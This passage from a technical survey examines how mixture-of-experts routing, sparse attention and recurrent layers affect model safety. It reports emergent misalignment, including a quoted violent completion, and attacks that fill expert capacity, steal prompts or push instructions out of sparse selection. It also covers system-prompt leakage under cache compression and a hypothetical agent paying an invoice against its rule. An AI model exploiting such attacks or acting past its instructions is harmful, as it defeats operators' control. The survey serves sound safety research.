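A more recent comparison covers much larger models but matches them less closely. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models and GPT-4o on 5,400 examples of code with security flaws, and separately on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Given an opening about a betrayal of trust, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

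The table gives the average score after fine-tuning on secure code minus the average after fine-tuning on insecure code, for eight of the open models and two random seeds. Using the secure-code score as the baseline excludes the harm that any fine-tuning might do. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Design | Total parameters | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
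| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mixture-of-experts | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Mixture-of-experts | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | Mixture-of-experts | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mixture-of-experts | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Mixture-of-experts | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
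| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds. Across all 13 models, the effect correlated with total parameters (r = 0.67), and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that size matters more than architecture. Their data can't establish this, because size, architecture and model family changed together: every open model above 70 billion parameters was a mixture-of-experts model, and the two with consistent effects came from DeepSeek and Qwen. The correlation also depends on counting total parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion, so by active parameters both would rank below the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

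The table still shows that a router is not enough to cause the effect, since gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-Instruct have routers and did not show it. A router is probably not necessary either, since the dense Llama-3.1-70B showed the effect with one seed and narrowly missed significance with the other. The two DeepSeek models have the same architecture and size but different training, and the effect was weaker in the base model. When the researchers fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned, including the dense ones.

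Misalignment also depended on the length of fine-tuning. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the insecure-coding task but showed no significant misalignment.

### Rounding differences in all models

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its weights haven't changed. Usually this is because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Testers can turn this off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Answers still vary at this setting, including in dense models.

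Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software may order the additions differently depending on the batch's size. A user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and that token affects the rest of the answer.

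The lab sent Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, but the fix required no change to its router, because the router always picks the same experts when its inputs and calculations are identical to the last digit.

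### How routing amplifies rounding

A rounding difference normally has only a small effect on a dense layer's output, but in a mixture-of-experts layer it can change which expert runs when two are nearly tied for the last place. In the toy layer from the first section, suppose that expert 2 has a score of 1, expert 4 has a score of 0.9999, and their outputs are (0, 2) and (0, −2). Expert 2 runs with a router weight of 0.27, and the layer's output is (0.73, 0.54). If rounding raises expert 4's score to 1.0001, expert 4 runs instead, and the output becomes (0.73, −0.54).

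The jump is roughly the router weight at the cutoff times the difference between the two experts' outputs. This limits its size, because the last expert to qualify normally has the smallest weight. In a model that picks eight experts with weights that add up to one, the smallest weight is at most an eighth. Dividing a layer into many small experts therefore probably produces more near-ties but makes each one less important.

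Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the same text is routed differently in serving and training software. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a serving program, and then ran the same text through Megatron, a training program, with the same weights. The two programs selected at least one different expert in about 10 percent of router decisions. Each token passes through 48 routers, and 94 percent of tokens took a different route in at least one layer.

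To measure the effect on the output, they divided each token's probability in the training software by its probability in the serving software. With r as this ratio, they averaged

r − 1 − log r

over about 20 million tokens. The result is zero if the two programs agree exactly. It was 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. For scale, a value of 0.0015 would result if one token in 200 doubled in probability and the rest stayed the same. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model.

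The two Qwen models differ in size and training, so this comparison alone does not show that routing was responsible. But Ma and colleagues also made the training software use the same experts as the serving software, which lowered the mixture-of-experts model's value to 0.00075 and removed nearly nine-tenths of its excess over the dense model. Since only the choice of experts changed, this is strong evidence that routing caused most of the excess.

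### Effects of other users' requests

A model's output can vary with batch size because batch size can affect rounding. With some routing methods, the output can also depend on the content of other users' requests in the same batch. An expert may have a capacity limit, the maximum number of tokens it can process from one batch. If more tokens are routed to it, some must go to another expert or skip the experts in that layer.

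*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes how an attacker could fill an expert's limited places so that other users' tokens can't use it. Suppose each expert can take two tokens and the software assigns places in batch order. If an attacker's request comes first and sends two tokens to expert 1, a later user's token can't use expert 1 even if the router scores that expert highest. The resulting change can be much larger than a rounding error. The attack depends on the order of requests in the batch, and it failed to cause an error in a test where the victim's request always came first.

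*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) examines a more extreme case, expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks tokens instead of each token picking experts. An expert takes the K tokens in the batch that score highest for it, where

K = γBL / N

for B requests of L tokens each, N experts and an average of γ experts per token. Whether an expert processes a token then depends on the scores of every other token in the batch, and some tokens may get no expert at all.

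Models that pick a fixed number of experts for each token, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, do not work this way. A server could still impose capacity limits on them, but it avoids the problem if it lets each expert process every token the router sends it. A tester who can only send requests to a company's server usually can't tell whether it imposes these limits.

### Reinforcement learning and routing replay

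Routing differences have caused the most trouble in reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. Developers typically generate answers with fast serving software and update the weights with separate training software. They also often spread one batch of answers over several updates, so the later updates use answers from a slightly outdated model. Training algorithms correct for this with a ratio for each token:

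w = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote the answer

They also limit the influence of tokens whose ratio is too far from 1, which researchers call clipping.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that each training update to the Qwen3-30B-A3B base model changed about 10 percent of the experts that ran for the same answer. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the ratio of each token's probabilities under the updated and earlier models. Because these probabilities come from partly different sets of weights, the ratio fluctuates sharply. GRPO training failed to converge properly unless the researchers also kept the choice of experts fixed.

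Their alternative, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If one token in a 4,000-token answer doubles in probability and the others stay the same, that token's ratio is 2 but the answer's ratio is only 1.0002. The effects of routing changes on individual tokens mostly average out. GSPO also needs a narrower clipping range, 0.9997–1.0004 instead of 0.8–1.27 in their experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends GSPO as the default for mixture-of-experts models but warns that clipping never takes effect if developers keep the old range.

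The reason GSPO works is less clear. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions with and without the ratio as a weight, both of which applied clipping to whole answers. The two versions' learning curves on Qwen3-30B-A3B mostly overlapped, so the benefit may come from the clipping.

Routing replay deals with the routes directly. The version that Ma and colleagues developed works like this:

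1. While the serving software writes an answer, record which experts the router picks for each token in each layer.
2. During training, run those experts for that token, whichever ones the router would pick now.
3. Calculate the router weights from the current scores of those experts, so that the router can still learn.

The table compares GRPO with and without replay. It gives the best score in each run and the step at which training collapsed, if it did. The mathematics scores are averages over several tests.

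| Model and task | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned; mathematics, 8 updates per batch | 48.8, collapse at step 120 | 68.1, no collapse |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned; mathematics, 1 update per batch | 62.2, collapse at step 60 | 71.8, no collapse |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base; mathematics, 1 update per batch | 61.7, collapse at step 105 | 70.7, no collapse |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B; software engineering | 31.8, collapse at step 90 | 38.6, no collapse |
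| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned; mathematics | 23.6, collapse at step 100 | 26.4, no collapse |

Before one of the collapses, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10 percent of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01 percent, and training slowed by only 3.45 percent. DeepSeek uses the same technique, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes as crucial for stable reinforcement learning.

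Other groups found less benefit from replay. In *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38 percent, but rewards rose just as well without it. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tried two forms of replay and found no satisfactory improvement in stability.

Part of the disagreement may come from how many updates the training makes with each batch of answers. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, using a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With one update per batch, correcting for the difference between the two programs gave the most stable training. With several updates, stable training also required clipping and replay. Ma and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. With one update per batch, a similar correction prevented collapse in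 the base model, but in the fine-tuned model it only delayed collapse from step 60 to step 105.

Replay also has the drawback that it trains the model on recorded routes, while the finished model chooses its own. *PR2* (2026) tries to reduce this mismatch by predicting how the router will change and using the predicted routes for both generating text and training. *Router Drift Control* (2026) lets the current router choose the routes and filters the training data by how far routing has drifted.

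These experiments measured reasoning and coding, not refusals. Developers will notice a collapsed run, but they could easily miss refusals that depend on the routes one program produces. Such refusals are possible in principle, because restoring all of OLMoE's routes from before its refusal training undid much of that training in the experiment described in the previous section. Switching software changed only about a tenth of router decisions in Qwen3-30B-A3B, probably mostly near-ties, so it should affect refusals much less.

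### Consequences for safety testing

A safety test measures a model together with the software that runs it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, describes an experiment in which Pape and colleagues changed only the serving software, keeping the weights, prompts, numerical precision and hardware the same. The success rate of jailbreaks changed by 8.9 percentage points. In one model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs. Some of the variation came from default settings that testers could correct, and some from numerical differences. Both also affect dense models, so testers should check for them before attributing such a change to the router. In Verma's own tests, changing only the code that computes attention altered the generated text for 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

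This matters especially for open-weight models, because many companies can serve the same weights with different software. A developer's jailbreak results may not hold on another company's server. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by matching the software version, precision and batch settings of the service they are assessing and repeating each test under realistic load.

Repeating a test matters because one run can easily miss a rare failure. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1 percent of independent runs, a user who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. At ordinary temperatures, random sampling usually adds more variation than rounding does. Batch and routing effects therefore matter most when testers set the temperature to zero and assume that one answer is enough, or when investigators try to reproduce an incident exactly.

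Software can remove variation caused by rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports fully repeatable output with a slowdown of about 34 percent, and repeatable reinforcement learning on the dense Qwen3-8B. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that gives bit-for-bit identical results in training and serving. That should prevent rounding from sending a token to different experts in training than in serving, but an update to the weights can still change which experts receive the token.

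Repeatable output does not make a model more robust. The router may still score two experts almost equally, and a trivial change in wording could reverse their order. With fully deterministic software, a tester learns no more from getting the same refusal 1,000 times than from getting it once, so testers also need to vary the prompt.

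## Sparse attention and the parts of the context it leaves out

While a router determines which weights process a token, sparse attention limits which earlier text can affect it, so a layer may skip a sentence meant to constrain the model. Researchers have shown that already trained models can start ignoring instructions when software discards part of their cache. There appears to be no published test of whether this also happens in models trained with sparse attention from the start.

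### How DeepSeek-V4 selects what to read

DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. One kind is selective, and *DeepSeek-V4* calls its method compressed sparse attention. For each new token it works like this:

1. Compress the cache. The layer keeps one merged entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average over eight tokens, its own four and the four before them, so neighbouring entries overlap.
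2. Score the entries. A small network called the indexer compares the new token with every merged entry.
3. Select the 1,024 entries with the highest scores (512 in the smaller V4-Flash).
4. Run ordinary attention over the selected entries and the 128 most recent tokens. The layer always reads these recent tokens, and reads them uncompressed.

The indexer's score for entry s is

Iₛ = Σ wₕ max(0, qₕ · kₛ), summed over 64 heads

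Here kₛ is a short key that the indexer stores for the entry, and the queries qₕ and weights wₕ come from the new token. The main attention uses different, longer vectors, so its relevance scores can differ from the indexer's.

Suppose the cache has three entries, the third holds an instruction, and the layer can read only two. The indexer has two heads, weighted 1 and 0.5, and their dot products are (2, 1) for the first entry, (1, 0) for the second and (0.4, −1) for the third. Negative products count as zero, so the scores are 2.5, 1 and 0.4, and the layer drops the instruction. If the main attention scores for the three entries are 1, 0 and 1, full attention would give the instruction 42 percent of the weight. After selection, the first two entries get 73 and 27 percent, and the instruction gets zero.

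The omission need not last, because every selective layer scores and selects afresh for every new token.

The heavily compressed layers attend to all of their entries, each covering 128 tokens, and to the same window of recent tokens. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, the first two of V4-Pro's 61 layers are heavily compressed and the rest alternate between selective and heavily compressed, so about 30 layers are selective.

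MiniMax's M3 selects parts of the context without compressing them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer divides the context into blocks of 128 tokens and scores each block by its best-matching token. The layer then reads the top 16 blocks in full, always including the block that contains the new token. Each group of attention heads selects its own blocks. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that M3 uses this method in 57 of its 60 layers.

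At one million tokens, the layers compare as follows, leaving out DeepSeek's recent window:

| Layer | Units in the cache | Units read for one new token | Text behind the units read |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, selective | 250,000 entries | 1,024 (0.4%) | About 4,100 to 8,200 tokens |
| V4-Pro, heavily compressed | About 7,800 entries | All | All tokens, 128 to an entry |
| M3, per group of heads | About 7,800 blocks | 16 (0.2%) | At most 2,048 tokens |

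V4-Pro's figure for text is a range because each entry draws on eight tokens, and adjacent selected entries share some of those tokens.

Selection has no effect in short conversations. Up to 4,096 tokens, V4-Pro has at most 1,024 merged entries and selects them all, and M3 reads everything up to 2,048 tokens. Many refusal tests use a single request of a few dozen words, so they don't test the effects of leaving out parts of the context unless the model writes a long answer.

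### Whether an instruction can go unread

Suppose a company uses a model as a purchasing agent, and the system prompt tells it never to pay an invoice without asking. After 700,000 tokens of emails and tool output, the agent begins to write a payment command. A selective layer will not attend to the instruction if the indexer ranks the instruction's entries below the top 1,024 while the model writes that command. The layer could also skip a warning in a document or a commitment the agent made earlier.

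A dense model can also ignore an instruction, but its softmax gives every earlier token at least a little weight. Sparse selection can remove that weight entirely. Standing instructions may be especially likely to be dropped, because an instruction such as "always ask first" may resemble nothing in the command it is meant to prevent, while a question about an invoice number resembles the text that contains the number. Whether the indexer selects the instruction anyway depends on what it learned.

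Developers train the indexer to imitate attention. *IndexCache* (2026) describes DeepSeek's procedure before V4, in which a short first stage trains only the indexer, to match the distribution of full attention, and a longer second stage trains the whole model with selection switched on. In the second stage, MiniMax compares the indexer with the main attention only over the tokens that the indexer selected. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* describes the same restriction for Qwen's sparse attention. If the indexer drops an instruction at this stage, the comparison doesn't penalize the omission. The model may then predict the next token badly, but that error can't correct the indexer directly, because selecting the top k tokens has no useful gradient.

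Other parts of DeepSeek-V4 make a complete omission less likely. The heavily compressed layers always attend to an entry that includes the instruction, but if the instruction is 20 tokens long, that entry also covers 108 other tokens, and the exact wording may be lost. The instruction can also affect later tokens indirectly, because they can attend to tokens near the start of the conversation, which could attend to the instruction when the context was still short.

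Making a new selection in every layer also helps. If each of 30 layers independently had a 10 percent chance of selecting the instruction, at least one would select it for 96 percent of new tokens. Real layers are not independent, so the actual figure would be lower.

DeepSeek's newer design makes the layers more dependent on each other. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on a model from September, describes layers that reuse an earlier layer's selection without scoring anything. In the second half of the network, one layer scores the whole context and passes on a pool of candidates, for example 16,384 entries. Later layers that make their own selection choose 512 entries from this pool, so they can't recover an instruction that is missing from it. The model also has no 128-fold layers to provide a coarse view of the whole context. Layers in the first half don't use the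 pool and may still select the instruction.

### Tests of models trained with sparse attention

The best-controlled evidence is about ability, not safety. Lai, Xu and colleagues trained models with 109 billion total and 6 billion active parameters on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention after a brief warm-up, and a third switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

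On RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that involve finding and combining items in long text, full attention scored 75.0 with 32,000 tokens of context, the model trained sparse scored 77.5 and the converted one scored 75.7. After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER with 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. At the same length, it scored 32.5 on the part of another long-context test that involves ranking and using retrieved documents, compared with 34.6 for full attention. Each design had one main training run, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

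These results make a general failure to find earlier text unlikely at these lengths. But the query in a retrieval task refers to the hidden item, which gives the indexer something to match, while a standing instruction has to take effect even when nobody mentions it. The evaluation did not test refusal, obedience to a system prompt, or resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes.

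M3's selection rule does not require a layer to read the first block of the context, but Lai, Xu and colleagues found that their trained models nearly always selected it. This protects at most the first 128 tokens of a system prompt. It is also weak evidence that the model uses the text there, because many attention heads put weight on the first token whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. An earlier version of the method required layers to read the first block and a window of nearby text. The RULER score at 32,000 tokens was 65.8 with that rule and 61.5 without it, while most other scores hardly changed.

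The published results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro cover much longer contexts. In a test of retrieving one of eight similar items from a long conversation, its accuracy stayed above 82 percent up to 256,000 tokens and fell to 59 percent at one million, according to Hugging Face. There is no dense counterpart to compare it with, so the drop could come from selection, compression or the ordinary difficulty of long contexts.

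DeepSeek has two nearly matched models for testing how sparse attention affects safety. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that the model's only architectural change from V3.1-Terminus is sparse attention, which DeepSeek added through continued training. There appears to be no published comparison of how well the two follow a system prompt, refuse harmful requests or resist prompt injection as the context grows. Their later training may also differ, so if V3.2 ignored an instruction that V3.1-Terminus followed, a tester would still need to force V3.2's layers to read the instruction's entries. If the model then obeyed, its failure to select those entries would be the cause.

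Sparse attention could make prompt injection either harder or easier. The indexer may leave out malicious text that has little to do with the task. But an attacker who can predict the indexer's scores could write text that ranks highly and pushes genuine instructions out of the selection. In M3, a single well-matched token is enough to bring in its whole block, and 15 such blocks would fill all the unreserved places.

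### Compression added to finished models

More evidence exists on cache compression, which serving software can apply to a model trained with full attention. Many compression methods evict (permanently delete) cache entries, whereas DeepSeek-V4 and M3 can skip an entry and still select it later. Models trained with full attention also had no chance to adapt to missing entries during training. The results therefore show what can go wrong when instructions become unavailable, but not how often this happens in natively sparse models.

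In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods on two dense models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt contained a defence, which told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a directive about how to answer. The researchers compressed only the system prompt, then either gave the model a task or asked it to reveal the instructions.

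With the defence placed first, the models kept following the directive even under heavy compression, but they began to disclose it, which a test of only whether they followed the directive would have missed. Leakage rose as compression removed more entries, and fell again only when too little of the directive was left to repeat.

Uneven eviction was part of the cause. StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, deleted more of the defence than of the directive, and so did SnapKV, which keeps entries that received high attention. When the researchers reversed the order of the two, the models followed the directive much less well. K-Norm removed similar shares of both, but it still often deleted the wrong tokens and performed badly. Protecting chosen keywords, or making each instruction lose an equal share of its entries, reduced the damage.

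Refusals of harmful requests seem to be more durable. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put 2,048 tokens of neutral text between a safety instruction and each of 200 harmful requests, then deleted all of the cache except the first four tokens and the last 30 percent. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 98.0 to 80.5 percent when measured by counting stock refusal phrases, but it was 99.0 percent before the deletion and 99.5 percent after when measured by a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. Human reviewers agreed with the classifier on 53 of the 56 disputed answers they checked, so the model was still refusing, but in different words.

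The phrase count did not change without the filler text or when SnapKV selected what to keep. In Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 96 to 39 percent, while the classifier still counted every response as a refusal. On a second set of harmful requests, however, the classifier found that Qwen2.5-3B's refusals fell from 97.0 to 92.5 percent, a drop of nine refusals in 200 requests.

The phrase count fell by 20 points even when the prompt had no safety instruction, so losing that instruction can't explain the change in wording. The model's refusals evidently came mostly from its weights. A company's own rule, such as the one about invoices, exists only in the context, so omission endangers such a rule more than it endangers refusals learned in training.

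Compression may still matter more when an attacker is trying to break the model's refusals. *AnchorKV* (2026) adjusts which tokens a compressor keeps, using a direction in the key vectors that is associated with harm. A moderate adjustment made the model safer and reduced general performance less than the compression itself did. With a very strong adjustment, 78 percent of attacks succeeded, more than with no adjustment.

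Researchers can also add selection without eviction to a model that has already been trained. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the original attention a fixed number of selected tokens would cover in the heads that look up distant text. With about 35,500 tokens of context, the 2,048 most attended tokens received 64.2 percent of the attention and the top 4,096 received 77.6 percent. Covering 90 percent took about 8,500 tokens. For a query about one planted fact, two tokens received 96.6 percent. A fixed budget is therefore ample for some queries and too small for others, and the paper's method varies it. A model trained with sparse attention can learn to concentrate its attention, so the same number of tokens may cover more of it.

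### Keeping instructions available

The simplest safeguard is to make every layer read the system prompt, just as M3 always reads the current block, but a long system prompt would take up much of the selection. A 2,048-token prompt would fill all 16 blocks that M3 selects, so the layer would have to read about twice as much or leave out everything else. In V4-Pro, the same prompt would take up 512 of the 1,024 places. This safeguard also protects only the system prompt, not a warning or promise that appears later.

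Another approach replaces omitted text with summaries. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Sparse Attention*, arrange the cache as a tree in which each node summarises 16 nodes or tokens below it. A layer opens the most relevant nodes and reads the summaries of the others, so every earlier token is represented in the attention calculation in some form. Qwen3-4B was adapted to this method with a short period of further training. At one million tokens, the adapted model read 1.16 percent as many entries as full attention and scored 60.5 on RULER, compared with 40.0 for the best alternative.

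At that length, each summary covers 16 or 256 tokens and contains the average of their values. That average may preserve the subject of an instruction but lose the word "not", a kind of loss that RULER does not test for.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) tests a method that gives the model more control over what its layers omit by having it declare which parts of the context it needs. In V4-Flash, the declaration limits both what the indexer scans in 21 layers and how much of the 128-fold cache the other 20 global layers read. An instruction outside the declared parts could then lose the coarse backup that those 20 layers normally provide.

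### Selection as a record for interpretability

Selection could make attention easier to audit. In a dense layer, every earlier token has some weight, so an investigator can't rule any of them out. In a selective layer, software can log which entries the layer read for each new token. Any entry the layer didn't select had no direct effect on that token in that layer. After the unauthorised payment, an investigator could check whether any layer had selected the instruction while the agent wrote the command.

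The log would be large, with about 31,000 selected entries per token across V4-Pro's 30 or so selective layers, and most of them may not matter. A fixed-size selection includes the same number of entries even when the model needs only one or two. In the planted-fact example, a log of the top 4,096 tokens would contain 4,094 besides the two that received nearly all the attention. A selected entry may get almost no weight, or later layers may cancel its effect. M3's first block would appear in nearly every log because of the attention sink.

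An entry's absence from the log also doesn't prove that its text had no influence. The agent may have read the instruction earlier, written "I need approval for this" in its reasoning, and later selected that sentence rather than the original instruction. In DeepSeek-V4, the instruction could also have influenced the output through the heavily compressed layers, where the log doesn't rule out any entry. In V4.1-Flash, a layer that reuses another layer's selection adds no new information about relevance. To show that an entry mattered, researchers still have to remove it and see whether the output changes.

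Some researchers make attention sparse to simplify circuits, the chains of components that produce a behaviour. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an already trained model further with a penalty on connections between tokens, while keeping performance close to the original. In a small model that adds two-digit numbers, this leaves a simple pattern of attention. Fewer heads carry information between any two tokens, so it is also easier to tell which head is responsible for a link in a circuit.

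DeepSeek's and MiniMax's layers read a fixed number of entries to limit computation, whereas the penalty removes every connection that the model can do without. A connection that survives is therefore better evidence of use than a place in the top 1,024. Barez and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it requires fine-tuning a trained model. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so a clear circuit in the sparse version may not be the one that the original uses.

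## Forgetting and overwriting in recurrent and hybrid models

A sparse-attention layer that skips an instruction can still select it for a later token, because the instruction stays in the cache. A recurrent layer instead blends all earlier tokens into one fixed-size state, and it permanently loses anything it overwrites or lets fade there. The full-attention layers in a hybrid model can make up for much of this loss, but how well they do so for safety-relevant instructions is largely untested.

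### How the state changes with each token

The recurrent layers in the newest Kimi and Qwen models use versions of the gated delta rule, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) introduced in *Gated Delta Networks*. Each head has a state S, which is a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers in both Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. For every token, the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, as attention does, and two further numbers between 0 and 1, a retention rate α and a write strength β. It then updates the state:

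Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and keys have length 1. The formula combines three steps:

1. Decay: multiply the whole state by α, which fades everything in it.
2. Erase: look up what the state now returns for the key k, and remove a share β of it.
3. Write: store the new value v under k, with strength β.

The layer reads the state by multiplying it by the query. The result is a mixture of stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

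In a small example, the state S has two-number keys and one-number values. It holds 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1), so S is (5, 3). A new token arrives with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 1, and α and β are both 1. For this key the state currently returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4. The layer erases that and writes 1, which changes the state to (2.36, −0.52). The new key now returns 1, but the first key returns 2.36 instead of 5, and the second returns −0.52 instead of 3. Without the erase step, the state would be (5.6, 3.8), so the old keys would return nearly the right values, but the new key would return 6.4 instead of 1.

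The delta rule thus stores the newest association accurately but makes older ones with similar keys less accurate. This is usually useful in a language model, for instance when a variable in a program gets a new value, but it can be a problem when the older association is a standing instruction.

Other recurrent layers use some or all of the steps in this rule. Mamba-2 decays and writes but does not erase. Lightning Attention, which MiniMax used, also has no erase step, and its decay rate is fixed in advance instead of depending on the token. Kimi Delta Attention has all three steps and replaces the single rate α with a separate rate for each of the 128 key dimensions, so a head can keep some dimensions while it clears others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that it still has only one write strength per token.

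### Limits on what the state can hold

A head with 128-dimensional keys can store at most 128 exact, independent associations, because at most 128 such keys can be at right angles to each other. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) derived this limit for linear attention. It also applies to the delta rule, because a matrix with 128 columns cannot return arbitrary values for more than 128 keys.

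Retrieval gets gradually worse as a state fills up, well before the state reaches its limit if the keys overlap. Suppose a head adds up associations with random keys and equally large random values, without decay or erasing. Two random keys of 128 numbers have a typical dot product of about 0.09, but with 1,000 stored associations, the combined interference is about 2.8 times as large as the value being retrieved. More memory only partly helps. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) splits the retrieval error of such additive memories into a part that shrinks as the memory grows and a part that depends on how similar the stored items are. Two rules about paying invoices, for example, could well have similar keys.

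According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K3 has 96 heads in each of its 69 recurrent layers. At 128 exact associations per head, those layers can hold just under 850,000, compared with a context of a million tokens. The number of distinct passages they can store is probably far lower, since different heads store different aspects of the same text.

Decay also limits how much the model retains. At a retention rate of 0.99 per token, about 0.004 percent of an entry is left after 1,000 tokens, compared with about 37 percent at a rate of 0.999. In the purchasing-agent example from the previous section, the rate would have to average about 0.999999 for half of an instruction to survive the 700,000 tokens of emails and tool output.

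A trained layer may manage this, because α depends on the token and the layer can learn to hold it near 1 through unimportant text and drop it sharply when the topic changes. K3 limits the drop so that a key dimension keeps at least 0.67 percent of its contents from one token to the next. This gives little protection over several tokens, since two tokens at that minimum remove about as much as 1,000 tokens at 0.99.

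Yang and colleagues tested how well 1.3-billion-parameter models using three different update rules could retrieve an item hidden in a longer text. The table gives the scores for texts of about 4,000 tokens.

| Update rule | Passkey | Number | Long identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (erases, no decay) | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Mamba-2 (decays, no erasing) | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet (both) | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

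Gated DeltaNet did well on the first two tasks but could rarely reproduce a long identifier, although it had scored 86.6 on that task at 1,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, its score for finding a number fell to 29.6, while its passkey score stayed at 91.8. The same layer could therefore look dependable or nearly useless depending on which retrieval test was used.

### What the full-attention layers recover

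Hybrid models compensate by keeping a full cache in some layers. While K3 writes the payment command, each of its 24 full-attention layers can match the current token's query against the key of the original instruction and copy the instruction's value into the residual stream. The recurrent layers that follow receive a vector that contains the instruction. K3 compresses each cache entry to 576 numbers, as codepointer explains, but every token still has its own entry.

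This backup depends partly on the recurrent layers. The query and the cached keys and values are all computed from a residual stream that includes the recurrent layers' output. K3's full-attention layers also have no positional encoding, the usual signal for token order, and rely on decay in the recurrent layers to indicate which tokens are recent. If the recurrent layers lose information about the current situation, the current token may not produce a query that finds the relevant rule, even though the rule is still in the cache.

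Some tasks require multi-hop reasoning, meaning several look-ups in a row. Suppose the system prompt forbids showing salary data to contractors, an email 50,000 tokens later mentions that Dana is a contractor, and much later Dana asks for the salary list. The model has to look up Dana's role and then the rule for contractors. Within one token's computation, the second look-up has to happen in a later layer than the first. A model with full attention in all 93 layers has many more layers where these look-ups can happen than K3 does. A hybrid that writes out the intermediate step can try the second look-up while computing a later token, so having fewer full-attention layers makes these tasks harder but not impossible.

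### MiniMax's return to full attention

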